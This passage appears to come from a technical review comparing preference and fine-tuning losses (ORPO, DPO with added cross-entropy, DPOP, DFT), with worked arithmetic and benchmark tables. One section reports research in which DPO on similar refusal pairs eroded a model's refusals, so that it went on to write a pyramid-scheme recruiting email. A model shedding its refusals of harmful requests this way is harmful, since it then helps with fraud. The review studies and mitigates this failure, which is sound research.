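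In the three-token example, let C be a one-token chosen response with a probability of 0.1, and B a rejected one with a probability of 0.3. Adding the preference term with a coefficient of 0.1 moves the implied target from (0, 0, 1) to (0.015, −0.106, 1.091). The negative entry pushes B down. After one step of 0.1 on the logits, B's probability falls to 0.299, whereas under plain SFT it rose to 0.302.

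### Why an odds ratio

A simpler term would use the ratio of P(chosen) to P(rejected). Hong and colleagues argue that this would suppress rejected responses too strongly while the model is still learning the basic task. They drew 50,000 random pairs of probabilities and found that the log odds ratio spread over a wider range than the log probability ratio. The same two probabilities therefore usually give a larger log odds ratio, so the model can reach a low loss with a smaller gap between the probabilities.

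The arithmetic is right, but the size of the benefit depends on how probable the responses are. The table shows how far P(rejected) must fall for the log of each ratio to reach 2.

| P(chosen) | P(rejected), probability ratio | P(rejected), odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.122 | 0.549 |
| 0.4 | 0.054 | 0.083 |
| 0.05 | 0.0068 | 0.0071 |

The odds ratio is much gentler than the probability ratio when the model gives the chosen response a high probability. When probabilities are low, as they tend to be for a model new to the task, the two ratios are almost the same. At the start of training on the worked pair, the odds ratio pushes the rejected response down harder, with a strength of 0.559 compared with 0.429 for the probability ratio. It becomes the gentler of the two only once P(rejected) falls below about 0.19.

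Hong and colleagues also trained a model with each ratio on UltraFeedback, a public set of about 61,000 preference pairs. With the probability ratio, the average log-probability of rejected responses quickly fell below −4. With the odds ratio, it fell that low only after the model had begun to overfit. But both runs used the same hyperparameters, and multiplying the log probability ratio by a constant above 1 widens its spread. They considered only the constants 0.2 and 1.

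Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned this constant when they compared ORPO's preference term with SimPO's, which uses the difference in length-averaged log-probabilities minus a margin. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, a Llama 3.1 8B model won 20.9 per cent of comparisons when trained with ORPO's term and 21.5 per cent with SimPO's, each with an uncertainty of about two points. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-14B scored 32.8 per cent with ORPO's term and 31.5 per cent with SimPO's. Neither ratio was consistently better, but these models had already been through SFT, so the tests do not show which ratio is safer in a single stage.

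### The original results

Hong and colleagues reported most of their results on AlpacaEval, in which a GPT-4 model judges whether an answer is better than one from a fixed baseline model. The baseline is text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, in version 1.0 and GPT-4 in version 2.0. The table gives win rates in per cent. Hong and colleagues took the figures for Llama-2 Chat and Zephyr, an assistant built on Mistral, from the public leaderboard.

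| Model | AlpacaEval 1.0 | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 2.7B, SFT | 48.4 | 0.1 |
| Phi-2 2.7B, SFT then DPO | 50.6 | 0.8 |
| Phi-2 2.7B, ORPO | 71.8 | 6.4 |
| Llama-2 Chat 7B | 71.3 | 5.0 |
| Llama-2 Chat 13B | 81.1 | 7.7 |
| Llama-2 7B, ORPO | 81.3 | 9.4 |
| Zephyr β 7B | 90.6 | 11.0 |
| Mistral 7B, ORPO | 91.4 | 12.2 |

Two Mistral models trained with ORPO scored 7.23 and 7.32 on MT-Bench, which rates two-turn conversations out of 10. These scores were strong for models of this size in 2024 and made ORPO popular, but they were weak evidence that its loss was better than the alternatives.

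The comparisons with Llama-2 Chat and Zephyr mix the effect of the loss with that of the training data. GPT-4 supplied the ratings in UltraFeedback and also judged the benchmark, so ORPO models trained on UltraFeedback were learning the judge's preferences. Llama-2 Chat was not trained on those ratings.

The problem with the controlled baselines is how poorly they performed. Phi-2 almost never won on AlpacaEval 2.0 after SFT, and DPO barely helped. Hong and colleagues could not evaluate Llama-2's outputs after either SFT or SFT followed by DPO. They took these results as evidence that ORPO learns quickly from limited data, but a fault in the baseline training is at least as likely an explanation. Zephyr's developers also used SFT followed by DPO, with DPO on the same preference data, and produced a good assistant. Hong and colleagues ran SFT for one epoch and fixed DPO's strength parameter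 at 0.1, while they ran ORPO for up to ten epochs on Phi-2 and Llama-2, with a different coefficient for each.

DPO did better against ORPO on the small OPT models, where a reward model trained on the same kind of preference data judged the responses. On HH-RLHF, ORPO won 42 per cent of comparisons with DPO at 125 million parameters, 49 per cent at 350 million and 71 per cent at 1.3 billion. On UltraFeedback, it won 49, 51 and 58 per cent. ORPO beat plain SFT in at least 69 per cent of comparisons at every size on both datasets. This is better evidence for the preference term, though SFT again ran for only one epoch.

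Training the Mistral model with a coefficient of 0.1 made the chosen responses more probable but did not make the rejected ones less probable. At 0.5, the chosen responses became more probable and the rejected ones less probable. At 1.0, both became less probable, the rejected ones faster. Both terms of the loss push the chosen response's probability up, so it must have fallen because lowering the rejected response's probability changed weights that the two responses share. The model trained at 1.0 was worse than the one trained at 0.1 at extraction, mathematics and reasoning, but better at role play and the humanities. On OPT-350M, a coefficient of 1.0 made only the rejected responses less probable, so a coefficient that suits one model and dataset may not suit another.

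### RRHF, SLiC-HF and CPO

Losses before ORPO also combined cross-entropy with a comparison of responses. In the table, s(y) is the total log-probability of response y, and a(y) is its average log-probability per token. The last column gives the preference term for the worked pair if both responses are 20 tokens long, with a margin of 1 for SLiC-HF and a β of 0.1 for CPO.

| Method | Preference term | Cross-entropy on | Data needed | Worked pair |
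|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | −log σ(log OR) | Chosen response | Preference pairs | 0.496 |
| RRHF | Sum of max(0, a(worse) − a(better)) over all pairs | Best response | Several scored responses per prompt | 0 |
| SLiC-HF | max(0, margin − s(chosen) + s(rejected)) | Demonstration or best sample | Preference pairs and an SFT model | 0 |
| CPO | −log σ(β s(chosen) − β s(rejected)) | Chosen response | Preference pairs; in translation, three candidates per sentence | 0.446 |

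In *RRHF*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) add a ranking loss to cross-entropy with equal weight. The ranking loss has no margin, so it is zero once two responses are in the right order. They found that multiplying the ranking loss by 10 or 100 made results worse.

RRHF depends on having good responses to rank. Yuan and colleagues used it to train Alpaca 7B, an early instruction-following model, on HH-RLHF prompts and scored the answers with a reward model, where higher is better. Alpaca scored −1.18 before this training. With the dataset's own two responses per prompt, RRHF lowered the score to −1.31. When they added four responses sampled from Alpaca, the score rose to −1.03, the same as with PPO, the standard reinforcement learning method. A developer who has only ordinary preference pairs may therefore gain little or even lose from RRHF. In one set-up with sampled responses, removing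 the ranking loss reduced the score from −1.03 to −1.14, so that loss accounted for most of the improvement over the original Alpaca.

*SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) starts from a model that has already been through SFT and trains it in a second stage with a combined loss. The margin term applies until the chosen response is ahead of the rejected one by a set amount. The cross-entropy term keeps the model close to its starting point without a second copy of the weights. The target for cross-entropy can be a human demonstration or the best of several samples, and the choice made little difference.

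Their experiments on summarising Reddit posts better isolate the effect of a preference term, because they include a model trained on the chosen responses alone. The figures are the share of summaries that a separate ranking model preferred to human-written ones.

| Training of a 770-million-parameter T5 model | Win rate | Average words |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 45.0% | 24 |
| Further SFT on the chosen summaries | 51.7% | 31 |
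| SLiC-HF on the preference pairs | 82.9% | 41 |
| Further SFT on the best of eight samples | 65.4% | 28 |
| SLiC-HF on ranked samples | 85.5% | 38 |

With both kinds of data, adding the comparison improved results far more than further imitation did. Some of the gain reflects length, since the SLiC-HF summaries were much longer. For ranked samples, the judge was also the same model that had ranked the training data. But crowdworkers preferred SLiC-HF too. For 100 posts, they chose the summary from the model trained on ranked samples 73 per cent of the time, the human-written summary 13 per cent, and the summary from each of the two SFT models 5 per cent. SLiC-HF still did better when Zhao and colleagues grouped summaries by length.

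Training directly on the preference pairs was less stable. Summaries kept getting longer, and Zhao and colleagues had to use the ranking model to pick a good checkpoint. They suspect this happened because other models had written the responses in the pairs. Using total log-probability may also have contributed. For example, a chosen response might have 30 tokens with probability 0.4 each, and the rejected one 20 tokens with probability 0.3 each. The chosen response is more probable per token, but its total log-probability is 3.4 lower, so the margin loss is 4.4. The model can reduce this loss by becoming less likely to stop early.

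CPO, introduced in *Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2024), also uses total log-probability. It was designed for machine translation, where human reference translations contain errors that SFT would teach the model to copy. According to *InPars+* (2025), a study of synthetic data for search systems, CPO collects three translations of each sentence, from a human, a stronger model such as GPT-4 and the model in training. It picks the preferred ones with an automatic metric that does not rely on the human translation, so a human translation can end up as the rejected response. CPO replaces DPO's reference model with a uniform one, which gives both responses the same probability and so drops out of the comparison. The resulting loss is the term in the table plus cross-entropy on the chosen translation.

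Some newer single-stage methods sample responses throughout training. *Learning to Align, Aligning to Learn* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2025) introduces GRAO, which trains a model to imitate a reference answer while reinforcing the better of its own samples. GRAO needs a reward model to score those samples, so it is closer to reinforcement learning than to ORPO. The paper does not compare GRAO with ORPO.

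### Comparisons with tuned baselines

Comparisons at default settings tend to favour ORPO. In *Is your multimodal large language model a good science tutor?*, Liu, Wang and Zhang (2025) trained a small vision-language model to explain school science. GPT-4o, acting as a pupil, rated the explanations from 1 to 5. ORPO scored 3.35, SFT 3.19, DPO 3.08 and SimPO 2.98.

In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained Qwen2.5 1.5B with 20 preference losses, using five random seeds for each, and tested the results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. ORPO scored highest at 53.9 per cent, while CPO reached 51.4 and DPO 49.8. ORPO's lead over DPO was not significant after correction for the number of comparisons, but a test with five seeds and a strict threshold could easily miss a real difference of four points. Plain SFT scored 54.4 per cent in a separate experiment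 on the same model, though it was trained on the dataset's reference solutions and the preference methods on the model's own attempts. Despite this difference in data, SFT's score suggests that ORPO's advantage over DPO here may come more from the cross-entropy term it shares with SFT than from its odds ratio. The ranking may also not hold for larger models. At 7 billion parameters, DPO beat SFT by seven points, but Li did not test ORPO at that size.

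Gorbatovski and colleagues ran the most careful test of the single-stage design. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback and searched over learning rates for each method. For single-stage ORPO, they also tried different coefficients and either one or two epochs. The table gives win rates in per cent. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are adjusted for the judge's preference for longer answers.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
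|---|---|---|
| SFT | 6.7 | 3.5 |
| ORPO in a single stage | 14.8 | 8.4 |
| SFT, then the full ORPO loss | 13.4 | 7.7 |
| SFT, then ORPO's preference term alone | 24.1 | 15.3 |
| SFT, then DPO | 23.4 | 17.5 |

Single-stage ORPO is much better than SFT alone but much worse than SFT followed by either DPO or ORPO's own preference term. The advantage of these two-stage methods comes from removing cross-entropy from the second stage rather than from the order of training, since the full ORPO loss did no better when it followed SFT.

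Gorbatovski and colleagues offer a reason. ORPO's preference term can be rewritten as

L_OR = −log P(chosen) − log(1 − P(rejected)) + log[P(chosen)(1 − P(rejected)) + P(rejected)(1 − P(chosen))]

For the worked pair this is 0.916 + 0.357 − 0.777 = 0.496, as before. The first term is cross-entropy on the chosen response and the second is unlikelihood on the rejected one. The preference term therefore already teaches the chosen response, so the separate supervised term may be redundant once the model has learned the basic task. The supervised term also tilts the update towards imitation. With a coefficient of 1, the best value in their search, it raises the upward push on the chosen response from 0.652 to 1.652 and leaves the downward push on the rejected response at 0.559.

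These results weaken the case for skipping a separate SFT stage, although ORPO's odds ratio is still a good preference loss. The SFT stage need not use much data. In a further experiment with a larger SFT dataset of about 208,000 conversations, Gorbatovski and colleagues found that 5 to 10 per cent of it, or roughly 10,000 to 20,000 examples, was enough for the preference methods to reach at least 95 per cent of the score they got with all of it.

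## Adding a supervised term to a preference loss

The best-known fault of DPO (direct preference optimization) is that the chosen responses can become less probable even as the loss improves. A common remedy is to add a cross-entropy term on the chosen response. The combined loss resembles those of ORPO and CPO, but here the model has already been through SFT, so it does not have to learn the task from the supervised term.

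### The DPO loss and likelihood displacement

For one preference pair, let Δ be the model's log-probability for the chosen response minus its log-probability for the rejected one. Let Δ_ref be the same gap under a reference model, usually the SFT model from which training starts. In the notation of Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, the loss is

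L_DPO = −log σ(β(Δ − Δ_ref))

and its gradient with respect to the model's weights is

∇L_DPO = −βw (∇log p(chosen) − ∇log p(rejected)), where w = σ(−β(Δ − Δ_ref))

The constant β sets the strength of the preference signal. The factor w is 0.5 at the start, when the model and the reference are identical, and shrinks towards 0 as the gap widens.

The preference loss depends only on the gap between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. Suppose training lowers the chosen response's log-probability from −20 to −30 and the rejected one's from −22 to −52. The gap grows from 2 to 22 and, with a β of 0.1, the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.127, even though the chosen response has become about 22,000 times less probable.

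Training can reduce the preference loss while the average log-probability of the chosen responses falls. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. It is benign if the lost probability goes to equally good responses, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

### Where the probability goes

The logits at a single position cannot explain the fall in the chosen response's probability. In the three-token example, with C chosen, B rejected and a β of 0.1, DPO's logit gradient is (0, 0.05, −0.05) and its implied target is (0.6, 0.25, 0.15), so C gains probability. Razin and colleagues prove that for one-token responses to a single prompt, the chosen token never loses probability if training changes only the model's output layer.

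The fall in the chosen token's probability comes from how DPO changes the hidden embedding, which represents the text so far. A model computes each token's logit as the inner product of this embedding and a vector belonging to the token. DPO moves the embedding in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. The subtraction cancels whatever the two vectors have in common, and moving in the remaining direction may raise a third token's logit more than the chosen token's.

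In a hypothetical example, each word's vector has two numbers, one for how affirmative the word is and one for how natural it is as a short answer. The chosen token is "No" and the rejected token is "Never", and the difference between their vectors is (1, 1). The table shows the effect of moving the hidden embedding by half that difference.

| Token | Vector | Change in logit | Probability before | Probability after |
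|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (−1, 1) | 0 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Never | (−2, 0) | −1 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Yes | (1, 1) | +1 | 0.10 | 0.24 |

The gap between "No" and "Never" has widened, so the loss has fallen, but "Yes" has gained the most. Training also changes the token vectors, which favours "No". Displacement occurs when the effect through the hidden embedding is larger than this one.

Razin and colleagues produced this reversal in real models. Their prompts asked whether the model would say a given statement, and each answer was one token. They fine-tuned each model on the preferred answers for one epoch, then ran 100 DPO steps on a single prompt in each run, using up to ten prompts per pair of answers. The table gives the largest fall in the chosen token's probability between two points in a run, averaged over runs.

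| Model | Chosen over rejected | Fall in the chosen token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | Spelling variants of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | "Yes", variants of "no" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | Variants of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | "Yeah", "yes", variants of "no" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Variants of "yes" |
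| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never", variants of "sure" |

When the two answers were opposites, the probability moved to harmless variants, such as the same word in lower case, but when they were similar, some of it moved to an answer with the opposite meaning. These reversals were often brief. In OLMo-1B, "Yes" had gained an average of 0.40 in probability after 5 steps of training to prefer "No" over "Never", but by step 25 a lower-case "no" had gained 0.90 and "Yes" was no longer among the leading tokens. In Gemma-2B, "No" ended far more probable than it began. The risk is therefore greatest when a developer stops training early or, as is usual, trains on each pair only once.

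For longer responses, the similarity of the hidden embeddings matters too. Razin and colleagues condense their analysis into the CHES score (centered hidden embedding similarity). If S is the sum of the hidden embeddings over a response's tokens, then

CHES = S(chosen) · S(rejected) − ‖S(chosen)‖²

A high score means that lowering the probability of the rejected response is likely to lower that of the chosen one as well. To test this, models were trained on sets of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, taken from five points in the ranking by score. The higher the score, the more the probability of the chosen responses fell, and with the lowest scores it rose. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict the falls.

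### Refusal training that reduced refusals

Two refusals of the same request are usually very similar, so displacement can easily do harm in safety training. Razin and colleagues took 435 unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench, a test set for refusals, and used 85 per cent of them for training. Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct each generated two responses per prompt. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not, and refusals were preferred. When both or neither response was a refusal, a reward model determined which was preferred. Both responses were refusals in more than 70 per cent of the pairs.

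One epoch of DPO reduced Llama's refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent and Gemma's from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent, with similar drops on the held-out prompts. For example, Llama had twice declined, in almost the same words, to write an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme, but it wrote the email after training.

With a batch size of 32, this took only about a dozen updates. But the learning rate was the highest at which training remained stable, 5 to 10 times the rates that Yuan and colleagues tried for DPO. A lower rate might do less damage.

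### The extra upward push

Let g₊ and g₋ be the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities with respect to the weights. In a small training step on one pair, DPO changes the chosen log-probability at the rate

βw(‖g₊‖² − g₊ · g₋)

This is negative when g₊ · g₋ is larger than ‖g₊‖², which means that pushing the rejected response down drags the chosen one down by more than DPO's direct push raises it. Adding −λ log p(chosen) to the loss changes the rate to

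βw(‖g₊‖² − g₊ · g₋) + λ‖g₊‖²

The new term is never negative. The chosen response now loses probability only if

g₊ · g₋ / ‖g₊‖² > 1 + λ/(βw)

With a β of 0.1 and a w of 0.5, a coefficient of 0.05 on the supervised term raises this threshold from 1 to 2. The protection grows during training because DPO's gradient shrinks with w, while the supervised term does not depend on w. But the derivation covers only a single pair, and updates on other pairs can still lower the chosen response's probability.

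The added term also gives the chosen response what *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes as high likelihood in an absolute sense, not just relative to the rejected response. In the three-token example, DPO leaves the logit of A unchanged, and A becomes slightly more probable as B falls. Adding the term with a coefficient of 0.1 moves the implied target from (0.6, 0.25, 0.15) to (0.54, 0.22, 0.24), so training takes probability from A as well as B.

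### A guard against errors in the reward

*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) derives the same loss by addressing a different problem. DPO implicitly learns a reward function, which scores each response. Because preference data are finite, many reward functions fit them equally well, and some give high scores to responses that nobody compared. A model trained to maximise such a reward learns to produce responses whose scores are wrongly high.

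Their example has three possible responses, a, b and c. The data contain only one comparison, in which a beats b, though c is actually the worst response. The DPO loss is lowest when b has a probability of zero, whatever the probability of a. A model that gives a and c a probability of one half each therefore has the same loss as one that always answers a. Adding a cross-entropy term on a removes this ambiguity, because that term is lowest when the model always answers a.

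The general argument replaces the learned reward with a pessimistic one. An adversary picks a reward function that fits the preference data but also minimises the reward of the model's responses relative to some baseline responses, with a constant η weighting this second aim. The adversary can give a low reward to a response that the data barely cover and still fit the data almost as well. The model maximises its reward against this adversary, with a KL penalty for diverging from the reference model.

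Liu and colleagues show that the order of the two optimisations can be reversed, which makes the best model for any given reward easy to write down. The reward then equals β log(p/p_ref) plus a constant for each prompt. When this expression replaces the reward in the objective, the constants cancel and the adversary's penalty becomes −ηβ log p(baseline response). If the chosen responses are the baseline, the result is the DPO loss plus a cross-entropy term with coefficient ηβ.

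The proof assumes that human choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one response to another is the sigmoid of the difference in their rewards. The true reward must belong to the class of functions being considered, and all rewards must lie between 0 and some maximum R. The data must cover the responses of the good model one hopes to match, but not every possible response. Reversing the order of optimisation also requires a compact class of rewards and a form of convexity that linear rewards have but neural networks may lack.

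Under these assumptions, the shortfall from the good model shrinks in proportion to 1/√N for N preference pairs. The constant of proportionality is very large because it contains (1 + exp(R))². For an R of 5 and 60,000 pairs, the bound at 95 per cent confidence is above 90, although the shortfall cannot exceed 5. The theorem gives a reason to expect the term to help, but no useful guarantee at realistic scales.

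The measured gains were small. Liu and colleagues trained each of two Zephyr-style 7-billion-parameter models with and without the term. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, the version with the term won 56 per cent of the time for the first model and 54 per cent for the second. Each figure is based on 150 prompts and has a standard error of about four points. On AlpacaEval 2, the term raised the length-controlled win rate from 21.2 to 23.3 per cent for the first model and from 15.4 to 15.5 per cent for the second.

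### Iterative reasoning preference optimization

The strongest evidence for the added term comes from mathematics. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) had Llama-2-70B-Chat write up to 30 solutions to each training problem. They paired solutions that reached the right answer with ones that did not, then trained the model on these pairs using DPO plus cross-entropy averaged over the chosen response's tokens. They then repeated the process with the new model. The cross-entropy term's coefficient was 1, the best of four values between 0.25 and 2. The table gives accuracy in per cent after one round. ARC-Challenge consists of multiple-choice science questions.

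| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 77.8 | 12.5 |
| SFT on the chosen solutions | 65.2 | 79.8 | 16.8 |
| DPO | 61.8 | 82.8 | 12.4 |
| SFT on the chosen solutions, then DPO | 60.3 | 83.5 | 10.5 |
| DPO plus cross-entropy | 73.1 | 84.8 | 17.7 |

On GSM8K, the combined loss gained 17.5 points, more than SFT and DPO gained separately, and three more rounds raised accuracy to 81.6 per cent. On MATH, most of the gain came from imitation, and on ARC-Challenge most came from the preference loss. Running SFT before DPO did not substitute for training on both terms together.

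Displacement explains only part of this. On GSM8K, the probability of the chosen solutions fell under DPO and rose with the added term. On MATH, it rose slightly under DPO, and the term still helped by five points. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that DPO fails in reasoning because the chosen response may be very different from anything the model would write. That cannot be the main reason here, since the model wrote nearly all the chosen solutions itself. Pang and colleagues note that it is unclear whether the term is necessary when the responses come from other models.

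### DPOP

DPOP (DPO-positive), which Pal and colleagues introduced in 2024, protects the chosen response only when it needs protection. It puts a penalty inside the sigmoid:

L_DPOP = −log σ(β(Δ − Δ_ref − λ · max(0, log p_ref(chosen) − log p(chosen))))

The penalty is zero while the chosen response is at least as probable as under the reference model. In the earlier example, the chosen log-probability fell from −20 to −30 and the DPO loss was only 0.127. With a λ of 5, the DPOP loss is 3.05 and w rises from 0.12 to 0.95, so the gradient pushes strongly to make the chosen response more probable again.

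Razin and colleagues show that giving the chosen response a larger weight than the rejected one has much the same effect as adding cross-entropy, because both add a positive multiple of ‖g₊‖² to the rate of change of the chosen response's likelihood. DPOP turns back into plain DPO once that likelihood has recovered, whereas cross-entropy keeps training the model to imitate the response. DPOP should therefore suit data in which the chosen responses are better than the rejected ones but not worth copying closely.

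### Filtering out similar pairs

If similar pairs cause the problem, a developer can remove them instead of changing the loss. Razin and colleagues tried both remedies on their refusal data. They tested coefficients of 0.01, 0.1 and 1 for the added term and kept the one with the highest refusal rate, which was 0.1 for Llama and 1 for Gemma. To test filtering, they ran plain DPO on the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. The table gives the change in the chosen responses' average log-probability.

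| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Effect on refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −59.2 | −48.1 | Large drop |
| DPO plus cross-entropy | +20.2 | +28.6 | No drop |
| DPO on filtered pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 | Larger increase than with cross-entropy |
| DPO on human-labelled pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | No drop |

Both remedies prevented the loss of refusals, but filtering raised the refusal rate more, even though the chosen refusals still became much less probable. The lost probability must have gone mainly to other refusals. A developer who looked only at the chosen log-probabilities would have picked the less effective remedy.

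One likely reason for the weaker result is that the cross-entropy term trains the model to produce every chosen response, even a harmful one. In some pairs, both responses complied with the unsafe request, so the chosen response was harmful. Filtering mostly removed these pairs and those with two refusals, and kept pairs with one refusal and one compliant response. The human-labelled pairs, which all contrasted a refusal with a non-refusal, caused no displacement either. Where such labels exist, using them to select contrasting pairs may work about as well as computing embeddings.

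The filtered set contained only about 18 pairs, although keeping up to 15 per cent of the data gave similar results. So few pairs are enough to correct one narrow behaviour in a model that already refuses most unsafe requests. But this is weak evidence about general preference training, where discarding 85 per cent of the data could hurt results.

### The 2026 coefficient sweep

Yuan and colleagues tested the added term on general instructions. After SFT, they trained Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback with coefficients of 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, and 0.03 scored best on AlpacaEval 2. They compared the added term with their own method, HyPO, which changes how DPO uses the reference model. All figures are in per cent. Agreement is the share of held-out pairs in which the model assigns the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one.

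| Loss | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 24.3 | 21.9 | 55.9 |
| DPO plus cross-entropy | 26.1 | 21.9 | 56.3 |
| HyPO | 28.8 | 28.5 | 60.4 |

HyPO addresses a different weakness. When the reference model strongly prefers the rejected response, DPO's weight w shrinks as soon as the trained model prefers that response less strongly, even if it still ranks the pair wrongly. With a β of 1, a reference gap of −3 and a current gap of −1, w is only 0.12. HyPO replaces Δ_ref with max(0, Δ_ref), which raises w to 0.73 in this example. Its loss still depends only on the gap, so it does not directly protect against displacement.

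The 1.8-point gain from adding cross-entropy is about the size of the sampling error on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, and Yuan and colleagues used the same benchmark to choose the coefficient. Agreement hardly changed, because the added term does not act directly on the rejected response.

Yuan and colleagues' best coefficient looks far smaller than the value of 1 used by Pang and colleagues, but their β, at 0.01, was also ten times smaller. They write the supervised term as a total log-probability, yet report that at a coefficient of 0.5 it roughly equalled the initial DPO loss of 0.69. The term itself must therefore have been about 1.4, which fits an average per token rather than a total. If so, for a 200-token response, cross-entropy initially added about 3 per cent to DPO's upward push on the chosen response in their best run, and 10 per cent in Pang and colleagues'. Cross-entropy supplied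 more than half of the upward push in the ORPO experiments of Gorbatovski and colleagues, where dropping it from the second stage greatly improved the results. The three results are compatible if cross-entropy helps when it supplies a small share of the push and hurts when it supplies a large one.

### Use in released models

*AIPO* (2024) adds the supervised term to a DPO variant for repeated rounds of training, citing Pang and colleagues and the technical report on Meta's Llama 3 models as precedents. Before the term was added, performance improved even though the chosen and rejected responses both became less probable, which is further evidence that a fall in probability is not always harmful.

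Liu and colleagues used the two released Zephyr models as baselines, both of which were trained without the supervised term. The older model has a length-controlled win rate of 13.2 per cent on AlpacaEval 2. Liu and colleagues' own DPO run on the same preference data reached 21.2 per cent, and 23.3 per cent with cross-entropy added. Other training details therefore mattered more than the extra term. The term is easy to try because TRL, a widely used open-source training library, can combine the DPO and SFT losses with a weight for each.

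## Changing how strongly each demonstrated token is imitated

Preference losses need rejected responses, and many datasets contain only demonstrations. A developer can still give each demonstrated token its own weight w:

L = −Σ w(t) log p(t)

Here p(t) is the probability the model gives the demonstrated token at position t. Plain SFT sets every weight to 1. Training treats the weight as a constant, so it scales the logit gradient without changing its direction. Xie and colleagues show that, for weights between 0 and 1, the implied target is a mixture:

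Q = w · (one-hot target) + (1 − w) · (the model's current distribution)

A weight of 1 trains the model to imitate the token fully, and a weight of 0 leaves the model unchanged. The methods below differ mainly in how they choose the weight.

### Dynamic fine-tuning

Dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), which Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, introduced, uses the model's own probability for the demonstrated token as the weight. This is the probability-weighted cross-entropy introduced earlier, and the mixture formula gives its target in the three-token example:

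0.1 · (0, 0, 1) + 0.9 · (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) = (0.54, 0.27, 0.19)

The weight comes from a comparison with reinforcement learning. There, the model writes a response y, receives a reward r(y), and training follows the policy gradient, which is the average of r(y)∇log p(y) over the model's own responses. SFT instead follows ∇log p(y*), where y* is the demonstration. This can also take the form of an average over the model's own responses:

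∇log p(y*) = Σ p(y) · [1(y = y*) / p(y)] · ∇log p(y)

The indicator 1(y = y*) is 1 for an exact copy of the demonstration and 0 for anything else, so only the term for y = y* is nonzero, and in that term p(y) cancels with 1/p(y). SFT therefore looks like a policy gradient with a reward of 1 for an exact copy and an extra weight of 1/p(y). Wu and colleagues argue that this weight distorts training by giving unlikely demonstrations too much influence. Multiplying by p(y*) removes the extra weight.

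For a whole response, that factor would be far too small to use. A 200-token response with a probability of 0.9 per token has a total probability of about 7 in 10 billion. Wu and colleagues therefore apply the correction to each token separately:

L_DFT = −Σ sg(p(t)) log p(t)

The stop-gradient operator, sg, makes the software treat the weight as a constant. Without it, training would lower the probability of any demonstrated token that starts below 0.37, where the slope of −p log p changes sign. Holding the weight constant makes training follow the gradient p∇log p, which equals ∇p. DFT therefore maximises the sum of the demonstrated tokens' probabilities, rather than the sum of their logarithms as cross-entropy does.

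### What the policy-gradient reading establishes

The derivation's result is exact, but it covers only a task in which the model sees the demonstrated text so far, samples one token, and earns a reward of 1 if that token matches the demonstration. DFT follows the policy gradient for this task, and cross-entropy does not.

The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the demonstrated token's logit has size 1 − p, which never exceeds 1. The 1/p weight therefore does not imply that cross-entropy is unstable, contrary to what Wu and colleagues suggest when they blame it for excessively large gradients. The weight would cause trouble if training sampled responses from the model, because a response with a probability of 0.001 would appear about once in 1,000 samples and then be weighted by 1,000. But SFT takes the demonstration from the dataset. *Aligning LLMs with Biomedical Knowledge using Balanced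 Fine-Tuning* (2025) makes the same point about the logit gradient, although it too starts from the policy-gradient reading.

The derivation also doesn't show that exact copying is a good reward. DFT keeps this reward, so a correct paraphrase gets no reward, just like a wrong answer. The model also never practises continuing its own text, which is a large part of the benefit of reinforcement learning. Wu and colleagues call this interpretation a theoretical lens, so the case for DFT rests on its results.

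They trained five models on 100,000 worked solutions from NuminaMath-CoT, a public mathematics dataset. The table gives average accuracy (%) on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 1.2 | 3.2 | 4.7 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1.0 | 6.3 | 11.0 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.6 | 9.8 | 18.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.9 | 18.0 | 31.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.3 | 23.6 | 37.2 |

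The gains are large for a one-line change, but some of them may come from how the answers were sampled. Wu and colleagues sampled each token in proportion to the model's probabilities (a temperature of 1), and one badly chosen token can ruin a long solution. This favours a loss that concentrates probability on the tokens a model already prefers, even if the model's reasoning is no better.

### A family of losses

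Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, place cross-entropy and DFT in one family:

f(p) = (1 − p^α) / α

As α approaches 0, f(p) approaches −log p, which is cross-entropy. At an α of 1 it is 1 − p, which has the same gradient as DFT. The slope of f with respect to p is −p^(α−1), and the slope of p with respect to its own logit is p(1 − p). The upward push on the demonstrated logit is therefore

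p^α (1 − p)

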